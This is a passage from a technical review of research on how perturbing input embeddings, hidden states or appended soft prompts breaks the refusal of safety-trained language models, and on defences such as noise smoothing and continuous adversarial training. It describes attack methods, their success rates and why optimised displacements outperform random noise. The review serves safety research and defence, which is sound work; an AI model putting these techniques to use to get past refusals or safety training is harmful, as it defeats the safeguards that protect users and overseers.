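By Granite's labels, all 400 requests failed on Qwen2.5-3B, each at least 90 times in 10,000 draws. If a failure counts only when both judges agree, 39 requests never failed on Qwen2.5-3B and 43 never failed on Qwen2.5-7B. Zero failures in 10,000 draws implies a failure rate below about 0.03%, so random coverage for these requests would be above 99.9%. However, the two judges together miss some harmful answers, so a few of these requests may have failed unnoticed. Dubey and colleagues broke every request in their set with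 far fewer runs, but they tested other models and used a broader standard for failure.

The risk also varies between displacements of the same request. Biroli trained a simple linear predictor on the hidden state at the end of the noisy request, before the model had written any reply. On unseen requests, it accounted for about 70% of the variation in Qwen2.5-3B's unsafe rate. In all five models, this kind of predictor had no predictive power at the embedding layer and worked best 80% to 95% of the way through the network. One can't tell from the noisy embedding whether a particular draw is dangerous, because the difference emerges as later layers process it.

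Very few directions seem to matter. On 30 requests, Biroli shifted the noise by less than 2% of its length in a direction calculated from the model, and the unsafe rate, as measured by Granite, rose from 5.6% to 38.1%. With an equally large shift in a random direction, the rate was 5.8%. A vector found by optimisation can lie mostly along a direction like the calculated one.

### Noise added inside the network

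Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to hidden states instead of embeddings. They drew 1,000 random directions and added each one at a middle layer, at every position of the request and the reply except special tokens. They used the 100 JailbreakBench requests, none of which drew an unsafe answer without the added vector.

With a vector added in a random direction, Llama-3.1-8B gave an unsafe answer to a randomly chosen request 4.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 3.8% of the time. The vector was 0.75 times as long as an average hidden state for Llama and 0.5 times as long for Qwen. At that strength, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by less than one percentage point, so its refusals weakened while its general ability stayed nearly intact. Llama's rate also depended on the subject, with unsafe answers to 13% of requests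 about fraud and 0.1% of those about economic harm.

These rates are lower than those of Dubey and colleagues, but the designs differ. Korznikov and colleagues chose strengths that preserved general ability, not those that produced the most unsafe answers. They took the model's most probable reply each time and counted incoherent replies as safe. On a single request, a vector twice as long as the hidden state raised Llama's rate to 18%. Adding the vector had much less effect at late layers than at early and middle ones.

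A hidden state has no token region, so these results cannot measure coverage, but they do suggest that the fragility is not limited to the embedding table. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report a related problem in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs*. Computing hidden states only approximately makes models cheaper to run, but the resulting errors can unintentionally weaken safety.

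Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, suggests a possible mechanism. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that seven jailbreak methods move the hidden states of harmful requests across a boundary, beyond which models are less sensitive to harm. Noise may sometimes push a hidden state across the same boundary, but this is a conjecture because Gao and colleagues did not study noise.

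### Noise as a defence

Noise can also make a model safer. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) introduces RESTA, a defence that makes ten noisy copies of the user's message. For each of the first 20 tokens of the reply, the model predicts a next token from every copy, and RESTA uses the most common prediction. The model then continues the reply from the original message, without noise. Twenty tokens are often enough because a reply that starts as a refusal usually remains one.

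Hase and colleagues tested the defence on prompts that earlier attacks had produced. Against GCG, which searches for a string of odd tokens to append to a request, it cut the attack success rate on Vicuna-13B from 94% to 9% with moderate noise and 2% with stronger noise. It was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in persuasive language. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 50% with mild noise and 30% with the stronger noise. Against a third attack, which combines a hand-written template with random search, the rate fell from 96% to 44%.

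The noise also made the model less useful. In AlpacaEval, where a judge compares replies with reference answers, Vicuna's win rate dropped from 61.5% to 57.7% with moderate noise and 50.3% with stronger noise. In IFEval, which checks whether replies follow exact instructions such as a word count, its score dropped from 47% to 31.4% with moderate noise and 27.5% with stronger noise. SmoothLLM, an older defence that alters random characters of the text, cut GCG's success rate to 7% but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 27.8%.

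The success against GCG and the results of Dubey and colleagues are compatible, because noise affects the two kinds of prompt differently. A GCG string is found by searching over exact tokens and works because of a rare combination of vectors, so almost any change weakens it. The model already refuses a plain harmful request, so noise can only leave the outcome the same or make it worse. PAIR's prompts rely on their meaning, which survives moderate noise much as GPT-J's definitions did. This probably explains why RESTA is weaker against them.

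RESTA's effect depends on the vote as much as on the noise. Suppose each of ten noisy copies independently has a 10% chance of producing an unsafe reply. Someone who tries all ten and keeps any success gets an unsafe answer 65% of the time, but at least six of the ten are unsafe only about 0.015% of the time. If the chance per copy is 70%, a majority is unsafe 85% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. This example simplifies RESTA, which votes on one token at a time, but it shows that voting protects a model only when most noisy copies still refuse. By the lower limits calculated above, Qwen2.5-1.5B could meet that condition under the noise used by Dubey and colleagues, but Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B could not. Hase and colleagues tested only crafted attacks, so it is still unknown how RESTA affects plain harmful requests.

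### Noise along the embedding's own direction

Hase and colleagues compared several kinds of noise. Isotropic noise adds an independent random number to each coordinate of the embedding e. Hard directional noise adds a single random number z along the embedding's own direction:

e ↦ e + z · e/‖e‖.

The standard deviations for isotropic and hard directional noise look very different because isotropic noise adds up over all the coordinates. In Vicuna-13B's 5,120 dimensions, a standard deviation of 0.04 per coordinate gives a total length of about 2.9. For hard directional noise, the standard deviation is the typical total length. Hase and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 1.2, compared with total lengths of about 0.7 to 2.9 for isotropic noise. Attack success fell over a similar range of lengths with both.

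Directional noise can only lengthen, shorten or reverse the embedding, whereas isotropic noise mainly turns it away from its original direction. Unless directional noise reverses the embedding, the first normalisation layer removes the change in length, and only later layers are affected.

A reversal is a much bigger change. If an embedding has length 1 and z has a standard deviation of 1, the noise reverses about 16% of the token embeddings in each copy. If all embeddings in the table also have equal lengths, the exit condition places the border of the token region exactly where the reversal begins, so lengthening an embedding never crosses a border, while reversing it always does. Directional noise can therefore change the text at lengths where isotropic noise almost never would.

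Hase and colleagues expected directional noise to preserve meaning better, but their results only partly support this. Hard directional noise gave the best balance between safety and usefulness against PAIR. Against the random-search attack on Vicuna, a softer variant did best, which scales the noise in each coordinate by the embedding's value there. On Llama-2-7B, noise at right angles to the embedding cut the success rate of the random-search attack from 69% to 0%, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell only from 51% to 48.9%.

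## Optimised displacement: what soft prompts can do near ordinary text

Instead of moving the input vectors in a random direction, as noise does, a search calculates which direction would change the model's reply most, moves the vectors a little that way and repeats from the new position. The resulting vectors form a soft prompt. Experiments with classification and image models show that soft prompts can stay very close to ordinary words and still make a model do something unrelated to those words. The best-known experiments on refusal put no limit on distance, so they don't show how small a displacement is enough to stop a model from refusing.

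### Why a search needs less room than noise

Let s(x) be a score that rises as the model leans towards answering a request, such as the log-probability of a compliant opening minus that of a refusal. For a short displacement z,

s(x + z) ≈ s(x) + g·z,

where the gradient g lists how fast s changes with each input coordinate. If z has length r, the largest possible change is r‖g‖, which occurs when z points along g. A random z of the same length typically changes the score by only r‖g‖/√D, where D is the number of coordinates. For one embedding of 4,096 dimensions, the directed step is 64 times as effective. For a request of 20 tokens, with 81,920 coordinates in all, it is 286 times as effective.

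A search has less room than random noise, however. To guarantee that the vector stays inside a token region, a search must keep it within the inner radius, which is at least 0.47 times the embedding's length for a typical token of Llama-3.1-8B. Random noise can be about 14 times as long as the embedding before half of the draws leave the region. The table compares the two for a 20-token request, assuming every embedding has length 1 and the gradient is equally large at every position.

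| Displacement of each token | Typical change in s, as a multiple of ‖g‖ |
|---|---|
| Directed, length 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Random, length 2 | 0.03 |
| Random, length 2, best of 10,000 draws | 0.12 |
| Random, length 14 | 0.22 |

Even at the edge of the region, noise has about a tenth of the effect of a directed displacement that is 30 times shorter. The formula is only reliable for short displacements, and it leaves out that noise can also drown out the original embedding, which probably explains much of the damage that long noise does to refusal. But the calculation fits Biroli's finding that a tiny shift of the noise in a calculated direction raised the unsafe rate far more than a random shift of the same size.

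Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, ask which short displacements can turn a refusal into an answer without changing how the model interprets the request. Let Y be a direction in the final hidden state that leads from refusing to answering, and let J be the Jacobian of that state with respect to the input coordinates. The gradient of the hidden state's component along Y is then JᵀY. Chen and colleagues remove the part of this gradient that would change the interpretation, and call the remainder a refusal-escape direction. When a displacement preserves the meaning, only its component along this direction affects refusal to first order, and random noise has almost no such component.

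They also prove that, under certain conditions, no setting of the parameters can remove these directions completely and still produce the desired behaviour on harmless requests. The proof assumes that a transformer computes an analytic function, which is a very smooth kind of function. Two analytic functions that agree throughout one small region agree everywhere, so if removing the directions near harmful requests requires one function and being helpful elsewhere requires a different one, the same layers can't compute both. This rules out only exact removal. A model whose refusal-escape directions were weak enough could still refuse everywhere within the inner radius.

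### Prompt Waywardness: almost any text, almost any task

Soft prompts began as an efficient way to adapt a model to a task. In prompt tuning, developers freeze the model's parameters and train only a short sequence of vectors, which they prepend to every input. Because the vectors are not words, researchers tried to interpret them by decoding each one to its nearest token. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested whether the decoded text reflects what the vectors do.

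One hypothesis is that for any model, task and target text, some sequence of vectors decodes to that text and performs the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. This should hold even if the text is irrelevant to the task or describes a contradictory one.

To find such vectors, they added a distance penalty to the usual training objective and minimised

loss(p) + γ · ‖p − E(t)‖² / L.

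Here p is the soft prompt, loss(p) is the model's average prediction error on the task when p accompanies each input, E(t) holds the embeddings of the target text t, L is the number of tokens in that text, and γ is the weight of the penalty. At γ = 0, the objective is that of ordinary prompt tuning. A very large γ would pull the soft prompt's vectors onto the text's embeddings and ruin their performance on the task.

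The main experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and five classification tasks. The 62 target texts were unrelated to these tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from The Pile, a large text collection. The table gives averages over all 62 texts, with three runs for each. Word overlap is an F1 score, which is 100% when the decoded words and the target words are the same.

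| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative loss | Word overlap with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or factual sentences (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
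| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

In four of the five tasks, the soft prompts decoded to the chosen text with at least 94% overlap and lost at most 2% of their accuracy. TREC, the fifth task, had the largest loss and by far the lowest overlap. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that effective prompts may be harder to learn for that task.

An overlap of 94% usually means that one word is wrong. Some of the wrong words suit the task. A soft prompt for grading film reviews decoded to "terrible sheep" where the target sentence ended in "passive sheep". In another example, "terrible" appeared in the middle of a line of code. The vectors that left their regions may therefore have contributed to the accuracy. They can't account for most of it, because soft prompts that matched the same two targets exactly reached 51.2% and 50.5%, compared with 53.6% and 52.0%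 for those with "terrible". For SST-2 and AGNews, a heavier penalty raised the average overlap to nearly 100% and lost less than 1% of the accuracy.

The target text made a small difference. In all five tasks, instructions for another task reduced accuracy more than random sentences did (3.3% against 0.7% for SST-5, for example), perhaps because instructions to do something else are slightly harder to override than neutral text. The researchers also wrote correct descriptions of each task and used those as targets. The average loss was 1.6%, about the same as for unrelated texts, so starting from the right words and staying near them gave the search no advantage.

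Short texts were harder to match. With four tokens, the soft prompt could keep its accuracy only if overlap stayed below 60%. With 14 or more, overlap was close to 100% and the loss was small, as one would expect if each extra token gives the search more room. Many harmful requests in the standard test sets have more than four tokens, so the difficulty of matching very short texts offers little protection in those cases.

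Larger models were easier to steer in this way. On SST-2, with overlap held above 98%, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), 0.5% to 0.7% for the two middle sizes and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to depth, because a deep network can compute very different things from slightly different inputs, and a soft prompt enters before the first layer. But the larger GPT-2 models also have higher-dimensional embeddings, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of dimension. It also doesn't show whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

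### How far this carries over to refusal

None of the five tasks involves refusal, and GPT-2 has no refusal training. Two other differences affect how hard the search is, in opposite ways. A wayward prompt has to work for every input in a dataset, whereas a failure of refusal needs only one displacement for one request, which should be easier to find. But GPT-2 received the film review or news story as undisturbed text and could ignore the meaning of the words next to it. When the harmful request is itself displaced, the search has to break the refusal while keeping the request intelligible enough for the model to give a harmful answer.

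The overlap also depends on the decoding rule. Khashabi and colleagues penalised Euclidean distance during training but decoded each vector to the token with the highest dot product. The two rules can give different tokens when embeddings differ in length, so the overlap by Euclidean distance could be higher or lower than the table shows.

A penalty discourages long displacements but still permits them if they improve the task enough, and a single vector outside its region changes the text. The exact matches show that wayward prompts exist with every vector inside its own dot-product region, but they do not establish how small a displacement would have been enough.

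### A strict limit around a single word

In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) imposed such a limit and measured it against the distance to the nearest other token. They studied three image models that take text as input: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates pictures; OWL-v2, which finds objects in them; and a version of CLIP, which classifies them. In each, a transformer first turns the text into vectors that guide the image task.

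The experiment replaced one word of a short prompt with a learned vector. The vector's job was to make the model draw, find or recognise a particular thing, such as a toy duck. It had to stay close to the embedding of an anchor, an existing word that usually had nothing to do with that thing:

‖v − e‖ ≤ δ · (distance from e to the nearest other token).

Here v is the learned vector and e is the anchor's embedding. The researchers set the limit δ to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. They trained 4,800 vectors, one for each combination of 40 visual concepts, 10 anchors per concept, three models and four values of δ.

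A δ of 0.5 is the inner radius, so every vector within that limit decodes to the anchor by Euclidean distance. Performance levelled off at this value in all three models, and doubling the limit brought no further gain. One vector whose nearest token was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Vectors near unrelated anchors did as well as vectors near the target's own name. So for these models, the small ball guaranteed to lie inside a word's region contains points that completely override the word.

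Random points in the same neighbourhoods behave differently from optimised ones. Trabucco and colleagues built linear maps from one model's embedding table to another's. The embeddings of ordinary words kept nearly all of their function after this transfer, and so did randomly chosen points near them, but the optimised vectors lost much of theirs. This suggests that a random point near "cat" still functions as "cat" across several models, while an optimised point exploits a peculiarity of one network. The earlier map illustrated the same combination of high random coverage and no worst-case coverage, although here the behaviour in question is the meaning of a word.

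The override also happens late in the network. When the researchers cut off the text transformer after its early layers, a vector trained to produce a sombrero from the anchor "strawberry" still produced strawberries. The sombrero appeared only when they kept nearly all the layers. Biroli found something similar for noise and refusal, where dangerous and harmless draws became distinguishable only in later layers. A defence that inspects the embeddings or the output of the first few layers might therefore detect little.

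One displaced vector was enough for the image model, while four were too few for GPT-2, probably because pointing an image model at a single object requires less than teaching a language model a whole classification task. Breaking a refusal is arguably closer to pointing at an object, since it may only require a push along one direction, but nobody has shown this for displacements this small.

### Where soft prompts go when nothing holds them back

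Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*. They found that soft prompts occupy different parts of the embedding space from natural language, and they warn that comparing the two directly may be misleading.

An example in *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* fits this finding. The nearest tokens to a soft prompt trained to make replies concise were "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09. In a space of 2,000 to 4,000 dimensions, the best match for a random vector among 128,000 tokens usually has a cosine similarity between 0.07 and 0.1. By this measure, the learned vectors were hardly closer to any token than random vectors would be.

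The findings are compatible because they concern different searches. Bailey and colleagues describe where soft prompts are found in ordinary use, when nothing in training keeps them near words. The experiments that penalise or limit distance from words show where a search can end when it has to stay close. Good solutions exist both close to words and far from them, but there is much more space far away, so an unconstrained search is likely to end there.

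Decoding a vector to its nearest token also doesn't show how close it is to that token. Every point in the space has a nearest token, so even a vector far from all embeddings lies in some token's region and decodes to that token. The decoded text is gibberish because the soft prompt wasn't optimised to decode to readable text.

### Soft prompts and refusal: the early results

Schwinn and colleagues made the best-known early measurements. They tested four models with 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, a version of Llama 2 for moderating content. After each harmful request, they added between one and 20 vectors optimised to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to help.

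The cumulative success rate counts a request as broken if any reply during the search succeeds. By this score, soft prompts tailored to single requests succeeded on 100% of requests for every model and number of vectors, except Vicuna with one vector, where the rate was 99.4%. A stricter score is based only on the first reply that begins with the intended words. By that score, the rates were slightly lower for three models and considerably lower for Llama 2. In one setting, the rate was 68.5% by the stricter score and 100% by the cumulative one.

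Both scores relied on a list of refusal phrases, so a reply could count as a success without being harmful. As a check, the researchers ran a classifier for toxic language. It gave significantly higher scores to replies obtained with soft prompts for three of the four models, all except Vicuna. That supports the claim that the attack did more than remove refusal phrases, but the classifier mainly detects explicit language and missed subtler harm.

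They then compared soft prompts with fine-tuning, the other obvious way to remove refusal from an open-weight model. They optimised a single soft prompt on a quarter of the requests and tested it on the rest. On Llama 2, the soft prompt had a success rate of 93.6%, compared with 88.8% for fine-tuning, which needed about four times as much memory. By this measure, soft prompts were at least as effective as a brief fine-tuning run, though a longer run might have closed the gap.

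Another experiment in the same study shows that repetition alone can produce much of a cumulative score. A version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books answered 3.6% of questions about them correctly. The best soft prompts raised this to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%. But asking each question 100 times without a soft prompt, with random variation in the replies, gave 27.8%.

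### What happened when others scored whole answers

Later studies used the same attack as a baseline and judged complete replies. In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran it on six models with 150 harmful requests and checked each full answer with a series of classifiers. The average success rate was 56.9%. On Llama 2 it was 74%, compared with nearly 100% in the original study. They attribute the drop to the attack's target, which is to make the model start by agreeing. The model may then still refuse or change the subject.

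Dubey and colleagues repeated the attack on the six models from their noise experiment and judged the answers the same way. The table compares their results with the rates for plain text. Each figure is the share of 100 requests that received at least one unsafe answer in 20 runs.

| Model | Plain text | With appended soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 95% |
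| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 88% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 70% |

The average with soft prompts is 81%. The increase is large for the three models that usually refuse plain requests, so the original finding still holds under stricter scoring, though at a lower level. Mistral-7B, however, almost always gave at least one unsafe answer to plain text, and the soft prompt made that less likely. This is probably because plain text produces varied replies over 20 attempts, while a fixed soft prompt typically produces the same kind of reply every time, so the extra attempts add little.

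That difference also helps to explain why, in the same study, random noise eventually got an unsafe answer to every request on every model, while the soft prompts did not. The noise was often about twice as long as the embeddings, the researchers chose its length to produce as many unsafe answers as possible, and each run used a fresh draw. The soft prompts aimed only at an opening phrase and left the request's own vectors unchanged. The noise was therefore the more successful attack, but the study didn't compare the two at equal distances, so its result is consistent with the calculation that a directed step is far more effective than a random one of the same length.

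These results can't measure coverage because the attack left the request's own embeddings unchanged. Schwinn and colleagues feared that changing them would degrade the quality of the text, so every word of the request reached the model as an exact row of the embedding table. The added vectors had no original token to stay close to, and the researchers put no bound on their length. They left a possible link between the size of the displacement and the model's robustness for future work.

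### Refusal inside the token regions

No published study appears to have tested refusal against optimised displacements that must stay inside the token regions. The noise experiment of Dubey and colleagues already shows that worst-case coverage fails for the six models they tested. The length of the shortest displacement that breaks refusal is still unknown, as is whether it is less than the inner radius.

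It may well be shorter, since in image models a single vector within the inner radius was enough to replace the meaning of a word. A request also has many tokens, and a search can move them all at once. The main reason for doubt is that the model must still understand the request to give a harmful answer. Chen and colleagues argue that directions that weaken refusal while preserving meaning generally exist, but their experiments don't demonstrate this for a plain request. They used the whole gradient at the plain request as their measure of harmful meaning, which makes the refusal-escape direction zero there by construction. It became nonzero only after they added empty positions to the input.

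Their other experiment comes closer to the question. For each combination of five models and five jailbreak methods, they collected 100 pairs of a request the model refused and a jailbreak version it answered. They then moved the input vectors in a straight line from the refused request to the jailbreak version and recorded where the model first gave a harmful answer. This happened in the first half of the path in a substantial fraction of cases, and within the first 5% in many.

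Where one word replaces another, 5% of the path is a small step. Two embeddings of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, so the vector moves 0.07, well inside a typical inner radius. But jailbreak prompts also insert new words. To make the two prompts the same length, Chen and colleagues filled those positions in the plain request with zero vectors, which are not the embeddings of ordinary words. After 5% of the path, each of these positions holds a short vector that points in the same direction as the inserted word's embedding. The first normalisation layer in these models enlarges short vectors, so the network may receive much more than 5% of the inserted word. The early failures therefore can't be counted as failures inside the regions of the original request.

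Yuan and colleagues (2025) and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025, *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*) altered the embeddings of harmful requests themselves and reported average success rates of about 96% and 89% on open-weight models. Both groups chose the size of the change by its effect rather than by the borders of the token regions.

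A direct test would resemble the experiment with image models. It would limit each token's displacement to a stated fraction of its inner radius, judge complete answers, and report the share of requests still refused at each limit. The results would be easy to compare across models because the limit adjusts to the spacing of each embedding table. The test would also have to cover recent models. The refusal experiments described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the four models Schwinn and colleagues tested date from 2023.

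Even then, a search can only show that refusal fails. If it finds no failure, a better search still might. Earlier work on image classifiers gives little reason for confidence, since Schwinn and colleagues note that a decade of research has made neural networks only slightly more robust to continuous attacks. Establishing worst-case coverage takes a mathematical proof that holds for every point in the region, and current proof methods work only for small regions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies them to BERT-tiny, a very small language model with no refusal to test, to check whether findings about its inner workings hold throughout a neighbourhood of an input. The proofs allow each coordinate of an embedding to change by 0.001 to 0.002. By the same measure, the largest change in any coordinate, the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The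 border of a token's region lies halfway to that neighbour, so the proofs cover about 2% to 4% of the distance to the border for a typical token.

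## Training models to refuse across a wider region

Developers can train a model on vectors displaced from the exact rows of the embedding table, so that refusal doesn't have to generalise from those rows alone. Researchers call this continuous adversarial training. In most published experiments, the displacements cover between a tenth and a quarter of the distance from a typical token's vector to the nearest border of its region. Models trained this way are much harder to break with ordinary text, but they also refuse many more harmless requests.

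### The search and the update

Each training step starts from a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. A search first looks for the displacement that makes the harmful answer most probable, with a limit ε on how far each token may move:

δ* = the δ that maximises log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every token i.

The update then changes the model's parameters to reduce

[ log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ*) − log p(y | E(x) + δ*) ] − log p(y_u | x_u).

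The bracket shrinks when the refusal becomes more probable at the displaced point and the harmful answer less probable. The last term, which uses an ordinary request x_u and a good answer y_u with no displacement, keeps the model from achieving a low loss by refusing everything. This is a min-max problem because the update minimises the probability that the search has just maximised. The next search then runs against the updated model.

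Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced this method for chat models under the name CAT. They also proposed a variant, CAPO, which resembles DPO. It computes

h = log p(y|E(x)+δ*)/p₀(y|x) − log p(ŷ|E(x)+δ*)/p₀(ŷ|x)

and reduces (h − 1/(2β))², where p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The preference for refusal is thus pulled towards a fixed target instead of growing without limit. This keeps the model close to the original, so CAPO needs no ordinary requests.

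The main attraction of the new methods was that they needed less computation than R2D2. That earlier method trained on text attacks found with GCG, which searches for odd tokens to append to a request. Finding one such attack took about 2,570 passes through the model, compared with 20 for a displacement. Over the whole training run, the new methods needed at least 299 times fewer passes.

### Early results against text attacks

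Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The table shows the success rates of GCG and of PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. The last column gives the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
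|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | original | 42.5% | 0% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 95% |

GCG became far less successful on every model. PAIR did not: CAT left its success rate unchanged on Phi-3-mini and still high on Mistral-7B.

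The displacement itself causes the improvement against GCG. When Gemma-2B was given CAPO's fine-tuning without the displacement, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, equal to one request. With a displacement from a single search step, it fell by 62.5 points.

### Training radius and inner radius

Comparing the limit ε with the size of a token region requires knowing the study's norm and unit of length. Xhonneux and colleagues use Euclidean length, apply the limit to each token separately and express it as a fraction of the model's average embedding length. *MixAT* (2025), a later method that also trains on rewritten requests, uses a Euclidean limit of 0.075 and otherwise follows CAT's settings, so its unit is presumably the same.

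No published study gives the inner radius for most of the models trained this way, so the table below uses the five embedding tables that Jia and colleagues measured. In these, a typical token's inner radius is at least 0.44 to 0.49 times its embedding's length. If all embeddings in a table have the same length, the inner radius is 0.51 to 0.63 times that length. Dividing the training radius by these figures gives the share of the distance to the nearest border that training covers.

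| Training radius | Models | Share of inner radius, typical token | Same, if embedding lengths are equal | Share for 99% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B (CAT), Phi-3-mini (CAPO) | at most 10–11% | 8–10% | at most 12–17% |
| 0.075 | Zephyr-7B (CAT), all *MixAT* models | at most 15–17% | 12–15% | at most 17–25% |
| 0.1 | Gemma-2B (CAPO) | at most 20–23% | 16–20% | at most 23–33% |
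| 0.1 or 0.3 | Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini (CAT) | at most 20–23% or 61–68% | 16–20% or 48–59% | at most 23–33% or 70–100% |

The last row has two values because the paper's main text gives a radius of 0.1 for these two models and its appendix gives 0.3. If 0.3 is correct, training covered more than half the distance to the border for a typical token and perhaps all of it for a few crowded ones.

Llama-3.1-8B is the only model for which both the training radius and the inner radius are available. *MixAT* trained it with a radius of 0.075, and a typical token in the model's embedding table has an inner radius of at least 0.47. Training therefore covered at most 16% of the distance to the border, or 13% if embedding lengths are equal.

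The other rows could be inaccurate if the embedding table is unusually crowded. In a table like GPT-J's, where all embeddings share a large mean, half the distance between two typical tokens is only about 0.35 times an embedding's length, so a radius of 0.075 would cover at least 21% of that half-distance. For an under-trained token whose embedding has shrunk almost to zero, the same radius could extend well beyond the border. Such tokens rarely occur in training requests, so they probably have little effect.

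*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) sets the limit at a Euclidean length of 0.05 for all six of its models. If Fu and Wang did not rescale it, its reach varies from model to model. In a table like Llama-3.1-8B's, it would be about a tenth of the inner radius if the embeddings had length 1, and about half if they had length 0.2.

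### What happens beyond the training radius

For a typical token of Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest ordinary token is at least 0.94 embedding lengths away, more than 12 times the radius that *MixAT* used. The displacements in training therefore never reach another token, and every text attack uses inputs that training did not include. GCG's lower success rate must come from generalisation, like the spread of refusal to new languages.

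Xhonneux and colleagues also attacked the trained models in embedding space. When the attack had to stay within the training radius, producing the harmful answer was harder than on the original models. With no limit on distance, the attack succeeded on all of them. The first test covers only a small ball around each token, and the second lets the search leave the token regions altogether. It is therefore unknown how often the trained models refuse between the training radius and the border of a token's region.

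The training could also improve random coverage, even though the noise is usually much longer than the training displacements. The first-order formula from the previous section implies that displacing each of 20 tokens by 0.075 in the most harmful direction changes the model's leaning towards an answer about ten times as much as random noise of length 2. A model that withstands the directed displacement should therefore withstand the noise's first-order effect. But long noise also obscures the original embedding, which training within a small radius doesn't prepare the model for.

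### Does a larger radius make a model more robust?

There is little evidence from real models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma-2B with different radii and values of β. They conclude in the main text that a larger radius makes the model more robust and less useful, but their appendix describes the opposite. As the radius grows from 0.0125 to 0.1, GCG's loss, which is higher when the attack is less successful, falls from about 14.9 to nearly zero, while the score on the MMLU knowledge test rises from 0 to 0.39.

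They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, so the correlation is suggestive at best.

Fu and Wang approach the question mathematically. They study a one-layer transformer without the usual non-linear steps. It receives N solved examples of a linear rule and has to predict the answer to a new one. In training, an adversary displaces the embedding of each example by up to ε. In the test, the adversary instead changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each, which stands in for a text attack that appends tokens to a request. They prove that the model's expected error under attack is at most

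O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1).

The σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs along each of its main directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound. Fu and Wang take this to be why training on displaced embeddings protects against text attacks.

The bound is too loose to establish this. In the proof, the constant at the end equals the average squared size of the correct answer. A model that always answers zero has half that expected error by the same measure, so the bound is always higher than the error of a model that ignores its input. If the embedding matrix stays fixed, the trained model's predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows. The theory therefore doesn't distinguish a robust model from the equivalent of one that refuses everything. The experiments don't test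 the role of the radius either, because Fu and Wang kept it at 0.05 throughout.

### Evening out the embedding table

The same bound is lowest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to the training loss,

β · Σ (σ_i − σ̄)²,

where σ̄ is the average singular value. The penalty pushes the embedding table towards an even spread in all directions, which counteracts anisotropy. It also means that training changes the table, so the borders of the token regions may move.

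The table compares the original models with CAT and the regularised version. The win rate is the length-corrected share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Win rate: original, CAT, regularised | GCG success: original, CAT, regularised |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 77%, 37%, 65% | 85%, 13%, 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 91%, 16%, 29% | 75%, 7%, 8% |
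| Llama-2-7B | 87%, 68%, 66% | 41%, 24%, 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86%, 46%, 30% | 11%, 3%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91%, 77%, 74% | 71%, 21%, 17% |
| Gemma-2B | 64%, 42%, 40% | 42%, 18%, 16% |

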